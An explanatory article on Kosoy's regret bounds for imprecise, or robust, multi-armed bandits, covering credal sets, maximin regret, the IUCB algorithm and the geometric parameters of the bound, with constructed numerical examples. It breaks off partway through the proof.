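# Vanessa Kosoy's regret bounds for imprecise multi-armed bandits

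## Bandits in which each arm has a set of possible outcome distributions

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each of $N$ rounds, a learner picks an option from a known, possibly infinite set and receives a reward, without knowing in advance how rewarding each option is. The options are called arms, after the levers of slot machines. Pulling an unfamiliar arm gives the learner information but may yield less reward than a familiar one, so a good learner has to explore, but not for too long. Regret measures how well the learner does this, as the total reward of a benchmark that uses more information than the learner has, minus the learner's expected total reward. If regret grows more slowly than $N$, the average regret per round tends to zero.

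In an imprecise bandit, each arm has a set of possible outcome distributions, and each time an arm is pulled, an adversary picks one distribution from its set. Vanessa Kosoy (2024) introduced the problem in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and gave an algorithm whose regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, $N$, for a broad class of such bandits.

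### The two classical settings

In a stochastic bandit every arm $x$ has one fixed reward distribution $H(x)$, and each pull draws from it independently of everything that happened before. The benchmark is the arm with the highest mean, so the expected regret is

$$N\cdot\max_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim H(x)}[r]\;-\;\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\mathbb{E}[r_n],$$

where $r_n$ is the reward in round $n$. Learning is possible because past pulls of an arm are evidence about future pulls of it. That is also the weak spot, since plenty of real processes drift, or react to what the learner did last week.

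Adversarial bandits drop the fixed distributions. At the start of each round an adversary sets a reward $r_n(x)$ for every arm, by any rule it likes, including rules that depend on the learner's past choices. The learner then picks an arm $x_n$ and sees only that arm's reward. Nobody can match the best arm of every single round against such an opponent, so the benchmark is more modest, namely the one fixed arm that looks best in hindsight:

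$$\max_{x'}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\mathbb{E}[r_n(x')]\;-\;\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\mathbb{E}[r_n(x_n)].$$

Here the learner has to randomise, because an adversary that could predict the next arm would put the worst reward on it.

With $K$ arms, the best achievable regret grows as $\sqrt{KN}$ in both settings. This bound isn't useful when the arms form a continuum, such as all possible dosages of a drug, so we then have to assume that the rewards of different arms are related. In a stochastic *linear* bandit, the arms are vectors and the mean reward of arm $x$ is $x^{\top}\theta$ for some unknown vector $\theta$, so the learner estimates the coordinates of $\theta$ instead of a separate mean for every arm. Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal (2008), in *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces*, made the weaker assumption of a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the payoff can change between nearby arms.

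Adversarial bandits with infinitely many arms also need an assumption of this kind, but it is harder to justify there. In the linear version, the adversary may change the reward function every round, but each function must be linear in the arm. Kosoy objects that this is often unrealistic, since in many problems a small change in the action can change the outcome a lot. Kosoy therefore proposes requiring only that the *set* of distributions available to the adversary vary regularly with the arm, while the adversary's choice within that set can vary arbitrarily.

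### Credal sets

Decision theorists already used credal sets, which are closed convex sets of probability distributions, for cases where nothing justifies picking a single distribution. The standard motivation is the Ellsberg paradox. Urn I holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn II holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. When offered $100 for drawing red, people usually value the bet on urn I more highly, and they do the same when the winning colour is black. No single probability of red in urn II can explain this, because the values of the red and black bets on each urn would then have to add up to $100. If the probability of red in urn II can instead be anything between 0.4 and 0.6 (an illustrative interval), and each bet is valued by its worst case, both bets on urn II are worth $40 and both bets on urn I are worth $50, which matches people's preferences.

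Requiring the set to be closed and convex loses no generality. An arbitrary set of distributions has the same worst case as its closed convex hull, so the two lead to the same decisions.

In an imprecise bandit the learner observes an outcome $y$ after each pull, and the reward $r(x,y)$ is a known function of the arm and the outcome. A hypothesis $H$ is a rule that assigns a credal set $H(x)$ to every arm $x$. The learner knows the class of possible hypotheses but not which of them is true. Under a given hypothesis each arm has a lower prevision, which is the smallest expected reward over all distributions in its credal set:

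$$\mathrm{ME}_H[r\mid x]\;:=\;\min_{\zeta\in H(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\zeta}\,[r(x,y)].$$

The maximin value, $V_H:=\max_x \mathrm{ME}_H[r\mid x]$, is the highest lower prevision of any arm. A player who knew $H$ could guarantee this much reward per round, on average, whatever the adversary did.

### How the game runs

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, later renamed the problem the "robust" bandit, and the plainest description of its rounds is the one that Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give under that name. One hypothesis $H$ from the class is true from start to finish. In each round:

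1. The learner picks an arm $x_n$.
2. Nature, the usual name for the adversary, sees the arm and picks a distribution from $H(x_n)$.
3. Chance draws an outcome $y_n$ from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives $r(x_n,y_n)$.

A nature policy $\nu$ is a rule that takes the whole history of arms and outcomes, together with the current arm, and returns a distribution in that arm's credal set. There is no other restriction. Nature can change its behaviour over time, or respond to the learner's habits. Write $\varphi$ for the learner's policy. The expected regret is

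$$\mathrm{ERg}_H(\varphi;N)\;:=\;N\cdot V_H\;-\;\min_{\nu}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\mathbb{E}_{\varphi\nu}\,[r(x_n,y_n)],$$

with the minimum running over every nature policy compatible with $H$. The aim is a single learner whose regret stays small under every hypothesis in the class.

The order of the moves matters a good deal. Nature chooses only after it sees the arm, so a round settles a distribution for the arm the learner pulled and for no other. Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, the journal version of the thesis, points out that "hindsight" is therefore not even well defined: the adversary never chooses the outcomes of arms that the learner left alone. (One can still stipulate what a particular nature policy would have done with another arm, but the play itself never settles it.)

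Randomising does not help the learner, because nature chooses the outcome distribution after seeing which arm the learner has drawn. Kosoy therefore works with deterministic policies. If the learner can hide its choice from nature, one can model this by treating each probability mixture over choices as an arm, so that nature sees the mixture but not the draw.

This problem is equivalent to a repeated zero-sum game with unknown rules. The learner moves by choosing an arm, and nature moves by assigning each arm a permitted distribution. Nature's payoff is the negative of the learner's reward. The rules are unknown in that the learner does not know which distributions are permitted. Regret compares what the learner can guarantee without knowing the rules to what it could guarantee if it knew them, a measure also used in earlier work on learning zero-sum games. No actual opponent need exist,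 since Kosoy treats the adversary mainly as a metaphor for whatever in the real world is too hard to model.

### A constructed example with two arms

Suppose there are three outcomes, low, middle and high, which pay 0, 0.5 and 1. (This example is not from Kosoy.) The true hypothesis fixes one probability for each arm and leaves the rest to nature.

| Arm | Fixed by the hypothesis | Left to nature | Worst-case expected reward | Best-case expected reward |
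|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P(high) = 0.4 | how the other 0.6 splits between low and middle | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | P(low) = 0.5 | how the other 0.5 splits between middle and high | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The worst case for arm 1 puts the free 0.6 on low, which gives an expected reward of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The worst case for arm 2 puts the free 0.5 on middle, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The maximin value is therefore 0.4, and the benchmark over 1,000 rounds is 400. A learner that always plays arm 1 has regret 0, while one that always plays arm 2 has a worst-case expected total of 250 and therefore regret 150.

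That remains true even if arm 2 would have earned more. Suppose nature holds arm 1 down to 0.4 but would have put all of arm 2's free probability on high. Playing arm 2 throughout would then have earned 500 in expectation, 100 more than arm 1. Kosoy's regret does not count this difference, as a hindsight benchmark would, because the true hypothesis did not guarantee the extra reward.

With only one hypothesis in the class, the learner has nothing to learn. Suppose the class also contains a second hypothesis, identical except that arm 2 has P(low) = 0.1. Under this hypothesis, arm 2's worst-case expected reward rises to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which makes it the better arm, and a learner that stays with arm 1 for 1,000 rounds has regret 50. To tell the two hypotheses apart, the learner should count low outcomes rather than average its rewards, because an average of 0.47 from arm 2 is possible under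 either hypothesis, depending on how nature assigns the free probability. This is one reason the framework has the learner observe outcomes and not just total reward.

Kosoy says this regret is weaker than adversarial regret, and a learner content with worst-case guarantees could miss easy gains. Appel and Kosoy partly address this concern by noting that several hypotheses, some looser and some tighter, can be true of the same environment at once. A learner with low regret under every hypothesis in the class must do about as well as the best guarantee among the true ones. For example, the generous version of arm 2 pays high with probability 0.5 whenever the learner pulls it. If the class also contains a hypothesis with exactly that distribution for arm 2, that hypothesis has a maximin value of 0.5, so a low-regret learner must average close to 0.5 in the long run. The learner can miss this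 gain only if no hypothesis in the class describes it.

Appel and Kosoy note that in robust decision problems with several steps per episode, regret against the best action in hindsight can be exponential in the number of steps, and that maximin regret avoids this impossibility result. This is a reason not to insist on the best action in hindsight as the benchmark, even though it is stronger.

### How the classical settings relate to it

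Stochastic bandits are a special case. If every credal set contains a single distribution, nature has no choice to make, the lower prevision is the ordinary mean, and the regret formula reduces to the stochastic one. Kosoy and Pathak express linear bandits in this framework by letting the outcome be the reward, a number between −1 and 1, and letting the credal set of arm $x$ consist of all distributions with mean $\theta^{\top}x$. Nature can then change the distribution from round to round but not its mean, and the regret is the same as in the original problem.

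Classical adversarial bandits are not a special case of this setting. Modelling them by putting every distribution into every credal set would let nature always choose the lowest reward. The maximin value would then equal that reward, and every learner would have zero regret, even one that ignores its observations. Adversarial bandit theory gets a meaningful guarantee from the same lack of assumptions only because its adversary fixes all the rewards before the learner moves.

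### Traffic lights

Kosoy's example is a city that sets the durations of its traffic lights each day and then measures the traffic. In the simplified version, two roads lead from a residential district, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. An arm is a choice of four durations, one for red and one for green at each of the two crossings. The outcome is the number of trips on each road, and the reward is minus the total time drivers spend waiting at red lights.

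Two numbers are fixed but unknown. One is the expected traffic on the crossing road, $\theta_{DE}$. The other is the expected number of leisure trips from the district, $\theta_A$, with beach and cinema taken together. How those trips divide between the two destinations depends on the weather, the films showing and perhaps the lights themselves, and the model leaves that to nature. In symbols, with $y_{AB}$, $y_{AC}$ and $y_{DE}$ for the trips to the beach, to the cinema and on the crossing road, the credal set is

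$$\{\zeta : \mathbb{E}_{\zeta}[y_{DE}]=\theta_{DE},\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\zeta}[y_{AB}+y_{AC}]=\theta_A\}.$$

For given light settings, the worst case is that all the leisure traffic takes whichever of the two roads has the longer wait, so settings with a good guarantee must avoid long waits on both roads.

A stochastic bandit does not fit because the split between beach and cinema has no fixed distribution. An adversarial bandit does not fit either, because there are infinitely many settings and the reward on a given day need not be linear in the durations, or even continuous. Drivers may change their behaviour abruptly when some red light becomes a second too long. The two constraints on expected traffic hold whatever the drivers do, and they are enough for Kosoy's square-root bound to apply. However, the bound measures the city's regret only against the best setting for worst-case traffic.

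In a second example with the same structure, a doctor adjusts a patient's doses every month. Two of the patient's symptoms respond according to known formulas with unknown parameters specific to the patient, and a third follows no pattern that anyone can model.

### Where the problem came from

The bandit work belongs to a larger project called infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for cases in which no hypothesis available to the learner describes the world completely. A Bayesian learner starts from a list of complete descriptions and shifts its belief towards the true one, and if the true one is missing, the usual guarantees lapse. Brittany Gelb's introduction *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a learner that assumes a coin of unknown bias and then sees one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run it assigns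 a probability of about two thirds to the side that is about to disappear. Kosoy and Alexander Appel, signing as Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, proposed in 2020 that a learner should aim to learn *properties* of its environment, such as "every other bit is a 0", even where the rest is beyond it. A hypothesis then becomes the set of all distributions with the property, and the learner judges its policies by the worst case in the set. (The full theory goes beyond credal sets. As *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains, its basic objects pair a probabilistic part with an offset term.)

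Kosoy developed these ideas as part of a research programme on AI alignment, and explained why the programme needs regret bounds in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). An optimal Bayesian learner does well on average over the worlds in its prior, but that doesn't guarantee it will do well in the actual world. A regret bound holds for each hypothesis separately, and it also gives how much data a learner needs before it acts nearly as well as if it had known the truth. Infra-Bayesianism had few results of this sort at the time. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), David Matolcsi called the general guarantees then available "pretty weak", though he found the approach plausible.

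The linear bandit was a natural place to start because it is about the simplest setting in which a learner has infinitely many options and bounds are still provable. Kosoy's agenda listed the analysis as a forthcoming paper in April 2023, and the thesis is dated 10 May 2024. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published a shorter version in July 2025, subtitled *Representing Irreducible Uncertainty as a Zero-Sum Game*, which omits the thesis's section on lower bounds. Kosoy preferred "imprecise" to "infra-Bayesian", which appears in neither title, because the regret bound holds in the worst case over the hypothesis class and involves no prior over hypotheses, so the result is not Bayesian in any interesting sense.

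## The linear hypothesis class and the IUCB algorithm

With infinitely many arms, a learner needs to use what it observes at one arm to learn about the others. Kosoy makes this possible with four assumptions about the hypothesis class, modelled on the stochastic linear bandit. The IUCB (imprecise upper confidence bound) algorithm is based on these assumptions.

IUCB averages outcomes, so they have to be points in a vector space, and they lie in a closed, bounded convex set $\mathcal D$. If there are finitely many outcomes, each becomes a corner of a simplex. For example, low, middle and high become (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), and the average of a run of outcomes is the list of their frequencies. The formal game also lets nature return points inside the simplex. This only gives nature more options, so any regret bound for the enlarged game also holds for the original.

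### What a credal set may look like

The first assumption is that credal sets constrain only the expected outcome. Each arm $x$ has a closed convex set $K(x)\subseteq\mathcal D$, and its credal set contains exactly the distributions whose mean lies in $K(x)$.

Suppose the learner pulls arm $x$ a total of $\tau$ times and nature changes the distribution every time. Each distribution's mean lies in $K(x)$, which is convex, so the average of the means does too. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which bounds sums of random steps that average zero given the past, the observed average outcome is within roughly $1/\sqrt{\tau}$ of this averaged mean. After many pulls it is therefore close to $K(x)$, whatever nature does. Kosoy notes that even in a stochastic bandit, fixing only the mean of each arm would weaken the classical bounds just slightly.

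If the outcome is a single number, this assumption excludes hypotheses about its spread, such as a known variance. A larger outcome space allows many of these hypotheses. For example, if the outcome is the point $(1, r, r^2,\dots,r^n)$, where $r$ is the reward, then the expected outcome contains the first $n$ moments of the reward, and a hypothesis can put conditions on any of them. With finitely many outcomes, the assumption excludes nothing, because the expected outcome is then the entire distribution.

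The second assumption, which is more restrictive, is that $K(x)$ must be the part of $\mathcal D$ that satisfies a set of affine equations. This allows the belief that high has probability 0.4, but not the belief about urn II in the Ellsberg example, that red has probability between 0.4 and 0.6, because that is a pair of inequalities. Kosoy's only stated reason for the assumption is that it makes an upper bound on regret much easier to derive. Simple examples with inequalities often turned out to have poor regret bounds, and a lower bound in the thesis shows that one cannot just drop the assumption. *linear infra bayesian bandits*, a post about the thesis, lists the advantage of affine credal sets among the surprising features of infra-Bayesian learning that have no analogue in classical theory.

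A bare reward signal is therefore usually too little feedback. If the outcome is just a number between −1 and 1, then $\mathcal D$ is an interval, and an affine equation on it either picks out a single point or allows the whole interval. In the first case, the arm has a fixed mean reward, as in a stochastic bandit. In the second, its worst-case expected reward is −1, so no learner would choose it for its guarantee.

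The moment construction avoids this problem. For example, if each reward is recorded as $(1,r,r^2)$, a hypothesis can fix the expected value of $r^2$ at 0.25. (This example is not from Kosoy.) The mean reward can then be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, because the square of a mean never exceeds the mean of the square. The arm's worst-case expected reward is therefore −0.5, and nature can still choose the mean within this range, even though the learner sees only the reward.

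### What the reward may look like

The third assumption is that the reward function $r(x,y)$ is convex and 1-Lipschitz in the outcome $y$. 1-Lipschitz means that moving the outcome by some distance changes the reward by at most that distance. Distance is measured in the norm whose unit ball is the smallest convex set containing both $\mathcal D$ and $-\mathcal D$.

Convexity guarantees that the expected reward of a distribution is never less than the reward at its mean outcome. Nature therefore gains nothing by spreading out its outcomes, and the lower prevision of an arm becomes a minimum over points:

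$$\mathrm{ME}_H[r\mid x]=\min_{y\in K(x)} r(x,y).$$

Under the Lipschitz condition, an average outcome near $K(x)$ has a reward close to that of some point in $K(x)$, so the learner can tolerate small errors. Neither condition restricts how outcomes change with the arm, so abrupt changes are still possible.

Convexity is a stronger requirement than Lipschitz continuity, which is mild. Suppose outcomes $t$ lie between −1 and 1 and the reward is $1-|t|$, which is not convex. At $t=0$ the reward is 1, but nature can keep the mean at 0 by tossing a fair coin between −1 and 1, and then the reward is always 0. When the reward is not convex, Kosoy replaces its value at each point with the lowest expected reward of any distribution with that mean. In the example this gives 0 everywhere. The replacement is convex, leaves every lower prevision unchanged and never exceeds the original reward, so a regret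 bound for it also holds for the original problem. However, the replacement can fail to be Lipschitz, or need rescaling, which makes the bound larger. If $\mathcal D$ is a polytope, such as a simplex, the replacement is always Lipschitz, with a constant that depends on $\mathcal D$.

### How the hypotheses relate to one another

The first two assumptions describe credal sets one at a time. The fourth ties the hypotheses together by giving each a parameter vector $\theta$ in a space $Z$ of finite dimension $D_Z$. A single known map $F(x,z,y)$ turns parameter vectors into equations, and under hypothesis $\theta$ the permitted mean outcomes of arm $x$ are

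$$K_\theta(x)=\{\,y\in\mathcal D : F(x,\theta,y)=0\,\}.$$

The values of $F$ lie in a space $W$ of dimension $D_W$, so each hypothesis puts $D_W$ conditions on the expected outcome. The map must be continuous in the arm and bilinear in the other two arguments, meaning linear in $z$ for fixed $y$ and linear in $y$ for fixed $z$. To write affine equations in this form, one gives every outcome an extra coordinate $y_0$ that always equals 1. (On a simplex, the sum of the coordinates already does that job.)

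In the traffic-light example, add to the two unknowns $\theta_{DE}$ (crossing traffic) and $\theta_A$ (leisure trips) a third parameter $\theta_c$ that always equals 1. The two conditions become

$$\theta_{DE}\,y_0-\theta_c\,y_{DE}=0,\qquad \theta_A\,y_0-\theta_c\,(y_{AB}+y_{AC})=0,$$

so $D_Z=3$ and $D_W=2$. The arm does not appear in these equations at all. The light settings affect only the reward.

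Kosoy and Pathak study a special case in which the equations have the form $Cy+Bx+d=0$, and a hypothesis consists of the unknown matrices $B$ and $C$ and the unknown vector $d$. When the outcome set is finite, as in the version that Appel and Kosoy use, $F$ acts directly on the vector of outcome probabilities.

The fourth assumption excludes classes that depend on their parameters in a truly nonlinear way, such as a mean reward of $\sin(\theta x)$ with $\theta$ unknown. Kosoy also requires the $D_W$ equations to be independent and to have at least one solution in $\mathcal D$ for every arm and hypothesis. Every hypothesis in the class therefore imposes the same number of conditions. This is a real limitation, because a class does not fit as it stands if it contains both a loose hypothesis, which fixes only the probability of a low outcome, and a tight one, which fixes the whole distribution.

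To see why it helps that the constraints are linear equations, suppose each pull revealed the exact mean of nature's distribution. After arm $x$ yields mean $y$, the true parameter vector must satisfy $F(x,\theta,y)=0$, which is linear in $\theta$. If the learner's current guess violates this equation, the equation does not follow from earlier ones, so the vectors that remain possible lie in a subspace of lower dimension. The learner can therefore guess wrong in this way fewer than $D_Z$ times. An inequality could rule out some vectors without lowering the dimension. Real observations are noisy, so no single one removes a dimension with certainty, and IUCB instead narrows the set gradually.

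### The stochastic linear bandit as a special case

To fit the stochastic linear bandit, with its mean reward $x\cdot\theta$, into the linear class:

1. Write the reward $t$, a number between −1 and 1, as the point $(y_0,y_1)=(1,t)$. The outcome set $\mathcal D$ is then a line segment.
2. Let the reward function return the second coordinate, $r(x,y)=y_1$. This is linear, and therefore convex.
3. Admit as hypotheses all vectors $\theta$ for which $x\cdot\theta$ lies between −1 and 1 at every arm.
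4. Set $F(x,\theta,y)=(x\cdot\theta)\,y_0-y_1$.

Since $y_0=1$, the equation $F=0$ means that $y_1=x\cdot\theta$, which fixes only the mean reward of each arm. Strictly speaking, $F$ as Kosoy writes it is affine in $\theta$, not linear, because the term $-y_1$ has no factor from the parameter vector. Adding a constant parameter $\theta_c=1$, as in the traffic example, gives $F=(x\cdot\theta)\,y_0-\theta_c\,y_1$, which is linear in $(\theta,\theta_c)$. The only other change is that $Z$ gains one dimension.

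### Optimism

Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms handle exploration through optimism in the face of uncertainty. In the simplest version, the learner keeps an interval of plausible values for each arm's mean reward and plays the arm whose interval has the highest upper end. If that arm is as good as its upper end, the learner loses nothing by playing it. If it is worse, its interval will shrink as the learner observes more rewards, and eventually another arm will have a higher upper end. For linear bandits, the learner instead keeps a set of plausible vectors $\theta$ and plays the arm with the highest mean reward under any of them.

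IUCB applies the principle of optimism to guarantees. It keeps a confidence set $\mathcal C$ of hypotheses it has not ruled out and acts on the one with the highest maximin value. As long as the true hypothesis is in $\mathcal C$, this value is at least the true maximin value.

To decide which hypotheses to rule out, IUCB measures how badly a hypothesis $\theta$ fits the average outcome $\bar y$ of an arm $x$. The fit is perfect when $F(x,\theta,\bar y)=0$. Kosoy defines the misfit as the distance $d(\theta;x,\bar y)$ from $\theta$ to the nearest parameter vector that satisfies this equation for the same $x$ and $\bar y$. That vector need not be a hypothesis in the class, and Kosoy extends $Z$ with constant offsets to the equations so that the distance behaves well. The norm that defines the distance measures a change in the parameters by the most it can shift the equations at any arm. In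 the stochastic linear bandit, $d(\theta;x,\bar y)$ equals $|x\cdot\theta-\bar y|$, the gap between the mean reward under $\theta$ and the observed average.

### One cycle of the algorithm

IUCB runs in cycles, and $\mathcal C$ starts out as the whole class. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Find the hypothesis in $\mathcal C$ with the highest maximin value, and let $x$ be its best arm.
2. Play $x$ again and again, and update the average outcome $\bar y$ of the cycle after every round.
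3. Stop after the first round $\tau$ at which
$$\sqrt{\tau}\cdot\max_{\theta\in\mathcal C} d(\theta;x,\bar y)\;\ge\;2(D_Z+1)\,\eta.$$
4. Keep only the hypotheses in $\mathcal C$ with $d(\theta;x,\bar y)\le\eta/\sqrt{\tau}$, and begin a new cycle with a fresh average.

The parameter $\eta$ sets how cautiously the algorithm eliminates hypotheses, and it must be large enough that, with high probability, the true hypothesis is never eliminated. The cutoff in step 4 shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\tau}$ because the random error in $\bar y$ shrinks at that rate.

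As a made-up example, let $D_Z=2$ and $\eta=1$, and suppose the largest distance stays at 0.5 throughout the cycle. The threshold is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6, so the cycle ends when $0.5\sqrt{\tau}$ reaches 6, after 144 rounds. IUCB then keeps only the hypotheses within 1/12, or about 0.083, of a perfect fit, so the largest distance falls sixfold. If the distance had stayed at 0.1 during the cycle, the cycle would have taken 3,600 rounds. In a real run the distance moves as the average changes, and $\eta$ is usually larger.

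The stopping rule guarantees a cut by a factor of at least $2(D_Z+1)$ every time a cycle ends, and the proof of the regret bound uses this to limit the number of high-regret cycles. The maximum in step 3 runs over all remaining hypotheses, so a cycle can end because the data contradict a hypothesis other than the optimistic one. In that case, the optimistic hypothesis can remain, and the algorithm may choose it again.

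Using the data to set the length of a cycle matters for the rate of regret. Kosoy and Pathak analyse a related algorithm in two versions. One plays each chosen arm for a block of $n$ rounds, where $n$ is fixed. Longer blocks give more accurate averages but add more regret when the arm is badly chosen, and the best choice of $n$ gives a regret bound of order $N^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. The other version checks the average after every round and ends the block as soon as the evidence is strong enough, much as IUCB does, which gives a regret bound of order $\sqrt N$.

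Finding the optimistic hypothesis in step 1 can itself be a hard computation, and Kosoy's analysis leaves its cost aside.

### Cycles that never end

The stopping condition may never be met. IUCB may play one arm until the horizon without learning which hypothesis is true, as a constructed example shows.

Suppose the outcomes low, middle and high give rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The class contains two hypotheses, $H_{\text{high}}$ and $H_{\text{low}}$. Both fix the probability of high at 0.38 for arm 2. For arm 1, $H_{\text{high}}$ fixes the probability of high at 0.4, while $H_{\text{low}}$ fixes the probability of low at 0.3.

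| Hypothesis | Worst case of arm 1 | Worst case of arm 2 | Maximin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H_{\text{high}}$ | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.4 |
| $H_{\text{low}}$ | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Suppose $H_{\text{low}}$ is true. IUCB starts with $H_{\text{high}}$, which guarantees a higher reward, and plays arm 1. If nature always gives low, middle and high outcomes the probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, both hypotheses are consistent with them, and the learner may never switch to arm 2, the better arm under $H_{\text{low}}$. But it earns 0.55 per round on average, above the benchmark of 0.38. To push the average reward of arm 1 below 0.38, nature would have to make high outcomes rarer than $H_{\text{high}}$ allows. The average would then drift away from that hypothesis, and with enough rounds left IUCB would discard it and move to arm 2.

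The general argument combines convexity, the Lipschitz condition and optimism. Let $\theta$ be the optimistic hypothesis, $x$ its best arm and $\theta^*$ the true hypothesis, and assume that $\theta^*$ is still in $\mathcal C$. After $\tau$ rounds of the cycle,

$$\text{average reward}\;\ge\; r(x,\bar y)\;\ge\;\mathrm{ME}_\theta[r\mid x]-\operatorname{dist}(\bar y,K_\theta(x))\;\ge\;V_{\theta^*}-\operatorname{dist}(\bar y,K_\theta(x)).$$

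The first inequality holds because $r$ is convex, the second because it is 1-Lipschitz, and the third because IUCB chose $\theta$ optimistically. The learner can thus fall short of the benchmark only to the extent that the average outcome departs from what $\theta$ permits. That departure is at most a constant times $d(\theta;x,\bar y)$, where the constant depends on the geometry of the class. While the cycle continues, the stopping rule keeps $d(\theta;x,\bar y)$ below $2(D_Z+1)\eta/\sqrt{\tau}$. The total shortfall over $\tau$ rounds is therefore at most of order $\sqrt{\tau}$. (The round that ends a cycle can break this bound, but a single round adds at most the range of the reward function.)

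In the stochastic linear bandit the constant is 1. With $D_Z=2$ and $\eta=1$ again, the average regret per round in an unfinished cycle is less than 0.06 after 10,000 rounds and less than 0.006 after a million. Kosoy and Pathak say of their own algorithm that the learner does not need to learn directions that the adversary never uses.

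## The regret bound, its parameters and its proof

A cycle of $\tau$ rounds adds regret of order $\sqrt\tau$ at most, but a run of IUCB can contain many cycles, and their regret adds up. The main theorem of Kosoy bounds the total. With a suitable $\eta$, the expected regret over $N$ rounds is

$$\tilde O\!\left(R\,S^{-1}D_Z^{2}\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt N\;+\;D_Z^{2}\,C\right)$$

under every hypothesis in the class, whatever nature does. The notation $\tilde O$ hides constant factors and logarithms. As before, $D_Z$ is the dimension of the parameter space and $D_W$ the number of conditions per hypothesis, while $C$ is the range of the reward function, meaning its highest value minus its lowest. $R$ and $S$ describe the geometry of the class. Neither appears in the classical theory, but lower bounds in the thesis show that a bound of this kind needs both. The powers of the dimensions are less final,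 and Appel and Kosoy later improved them.

Neither the number of arms nor the dimension of the space they lie in appears in the bound. IUCB only plays arms that are best under some hypothesis, and the definition of regret involves only these arms. Because a hypothesis has $D_Z$ coordinates, these arms effectively form a family of at most $D_Z$ dimensions. A doctor who adjusts fifty medicines instead of five therefore gets the same bound, as long as the number of unknown parameters stays the same.

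### S: how sharply a hypothesis cuts the outcome set

The equations of a hypothesis have solutions outside the outcome set $\mathcal D$ as well as inside it. Together, the solutions for a given arm form an affine space $L$, such as a line or a plane, and the permitted mean outcomes are the part of $L$ inside $\mathcal D$. To define the generalized sine, Kosoy takes a point $p$ of $L$ outside $\mathcal D$ and divides its distance from $\mathcal D$ by its distance from the permitted part. The sine is the smallest value that this ratio can approach:

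$$\sin(L,\mathcal D)\;=\;\inf_{p\in L\setminus\mathcal D}\;\frac{\operatorname{dist}(p,\mathcal D)}{\operatorname{dist}(p,L\cap\mathcal D)}.$$

$S$ is the smallest sine over all arms and hypotheses. It is at most 1, because the permitted part lies in $\mathcal D$ and so cannot be closer to $p$ than $\mathcal D$ is.

Suppose $\mathcal D$ is a disc of radius 1 and $L$ is a line at distance $h$ from its centre. The generalized sine is then $\sqrt{1-h^2}$, the ordinary sine of the angle between the line and the edge of the disc where they cross. It is 1 for a line through the centre and about 0.14 at $h=0.99$. For a tangent the sine is 0, so the regret bound is infinite.

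A small sine is a problem because the learner tests a hypothesis by how closely the average outcome satisfies its equations, while regret depends on how far the average is from the permitted outcomes. On the disc with $h=0.99$, some points of $\mathcal D$ are within 0.01 of the line but almost 0.06 from the short segment that the hypothesis permits. Nature can choose such a point, and the learner will need many rounds to detect that the hypothesis is violated.

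When there are finitely many outcomes, many natural hypotheses have a large sine:

- Fixing the probability of one event gives a sine of 1, as does fixing one conditional probability.
- Fixing the probabilities of $k$ events gives at least $1/k$, provided that every combination of the events is possible.
- If a credal set contains a distribution that gives every outcome a probability of at least $p$, the sine is at least $p$.
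- If an outcome has several components in a fixed order, and a hypothesis restricts the distribution of each component given the earlier ones, the sine of the whole is at least the smallest sine among those restrictions.

The last rule makes conditional probabilities especially convenient, because a modeller can combine many of them and keep $S$ at 1, as long as each describes a component in terms of earlier ones.

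### R: how unevenly the equations respond

$R$ is the largest norm of any parameter vector in the class. When each hypothesis imposes a single equation, $R$ is the size of the largest equation, over all arms and hypotheses, divided by the size of the smallest. The size of an equation here is the most that an outcome change of length 1 can shift its value.

Part of this unevenness may come only from the notation. Multiplying a parameter vector by 100 multiplies its equations by 100 without changing their solutions. One can also multiply the equations of every hypothesis at a given arm by a common factor. Neither change affects the credal sets, so Kosoy advises choosing the scaling that makes $R$ smallest.

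Two constructed examples, each with two arms and two hypotheses, show that rescaling can lower $R$ in some cases but not in others. In the first, one hypothesis has equations of size 1 at both arms and the other has equations of size 10 at both. Dividing the larger parameter vector by 10 brings $R$ down to 1. In the second, the sizes at the two arms are 1 and 10 for one hypothesis and 10 and 1 for the other. $R$ is then 10, and no rescaling of arms and hypotheses can lower it.

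In many classes with one equation per hypothesis, each arm has an invertible linear map that turns parameter vectors into equations. For these classes, Kosoy shows that a suitable scaling makes $R$ at most the largest condition number of these maps. The condition number of an invertible linear map is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, divided by the smallest. In classes where every hypothesis fixes the whole expected outcome through an affine function of its parameters, $R$ is at most 2.

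### Keeping the true hypothesis

The proof first shows that IUCB is unlikely to discard the true hypothesis $\theta^*$. Suppose the learner plays an arm $\tau$ times in a row. Kosoy applies the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality to $D_W$ coordinates of the average outcome and finds that its distance from the solution space of $\theta^*$ exceeds $\delta$ with probability at most

$$2D_W\exp\!\left(-\frac{c\,\tau\delta^2}{D_W^{5/3}}\right)$$

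for some constant $c>0$. The power of $D_W$ comes from a 1995 theorem by Giannopoulos, which limits how much an arbitrary norm can differ from the sum of absolute coordinates.

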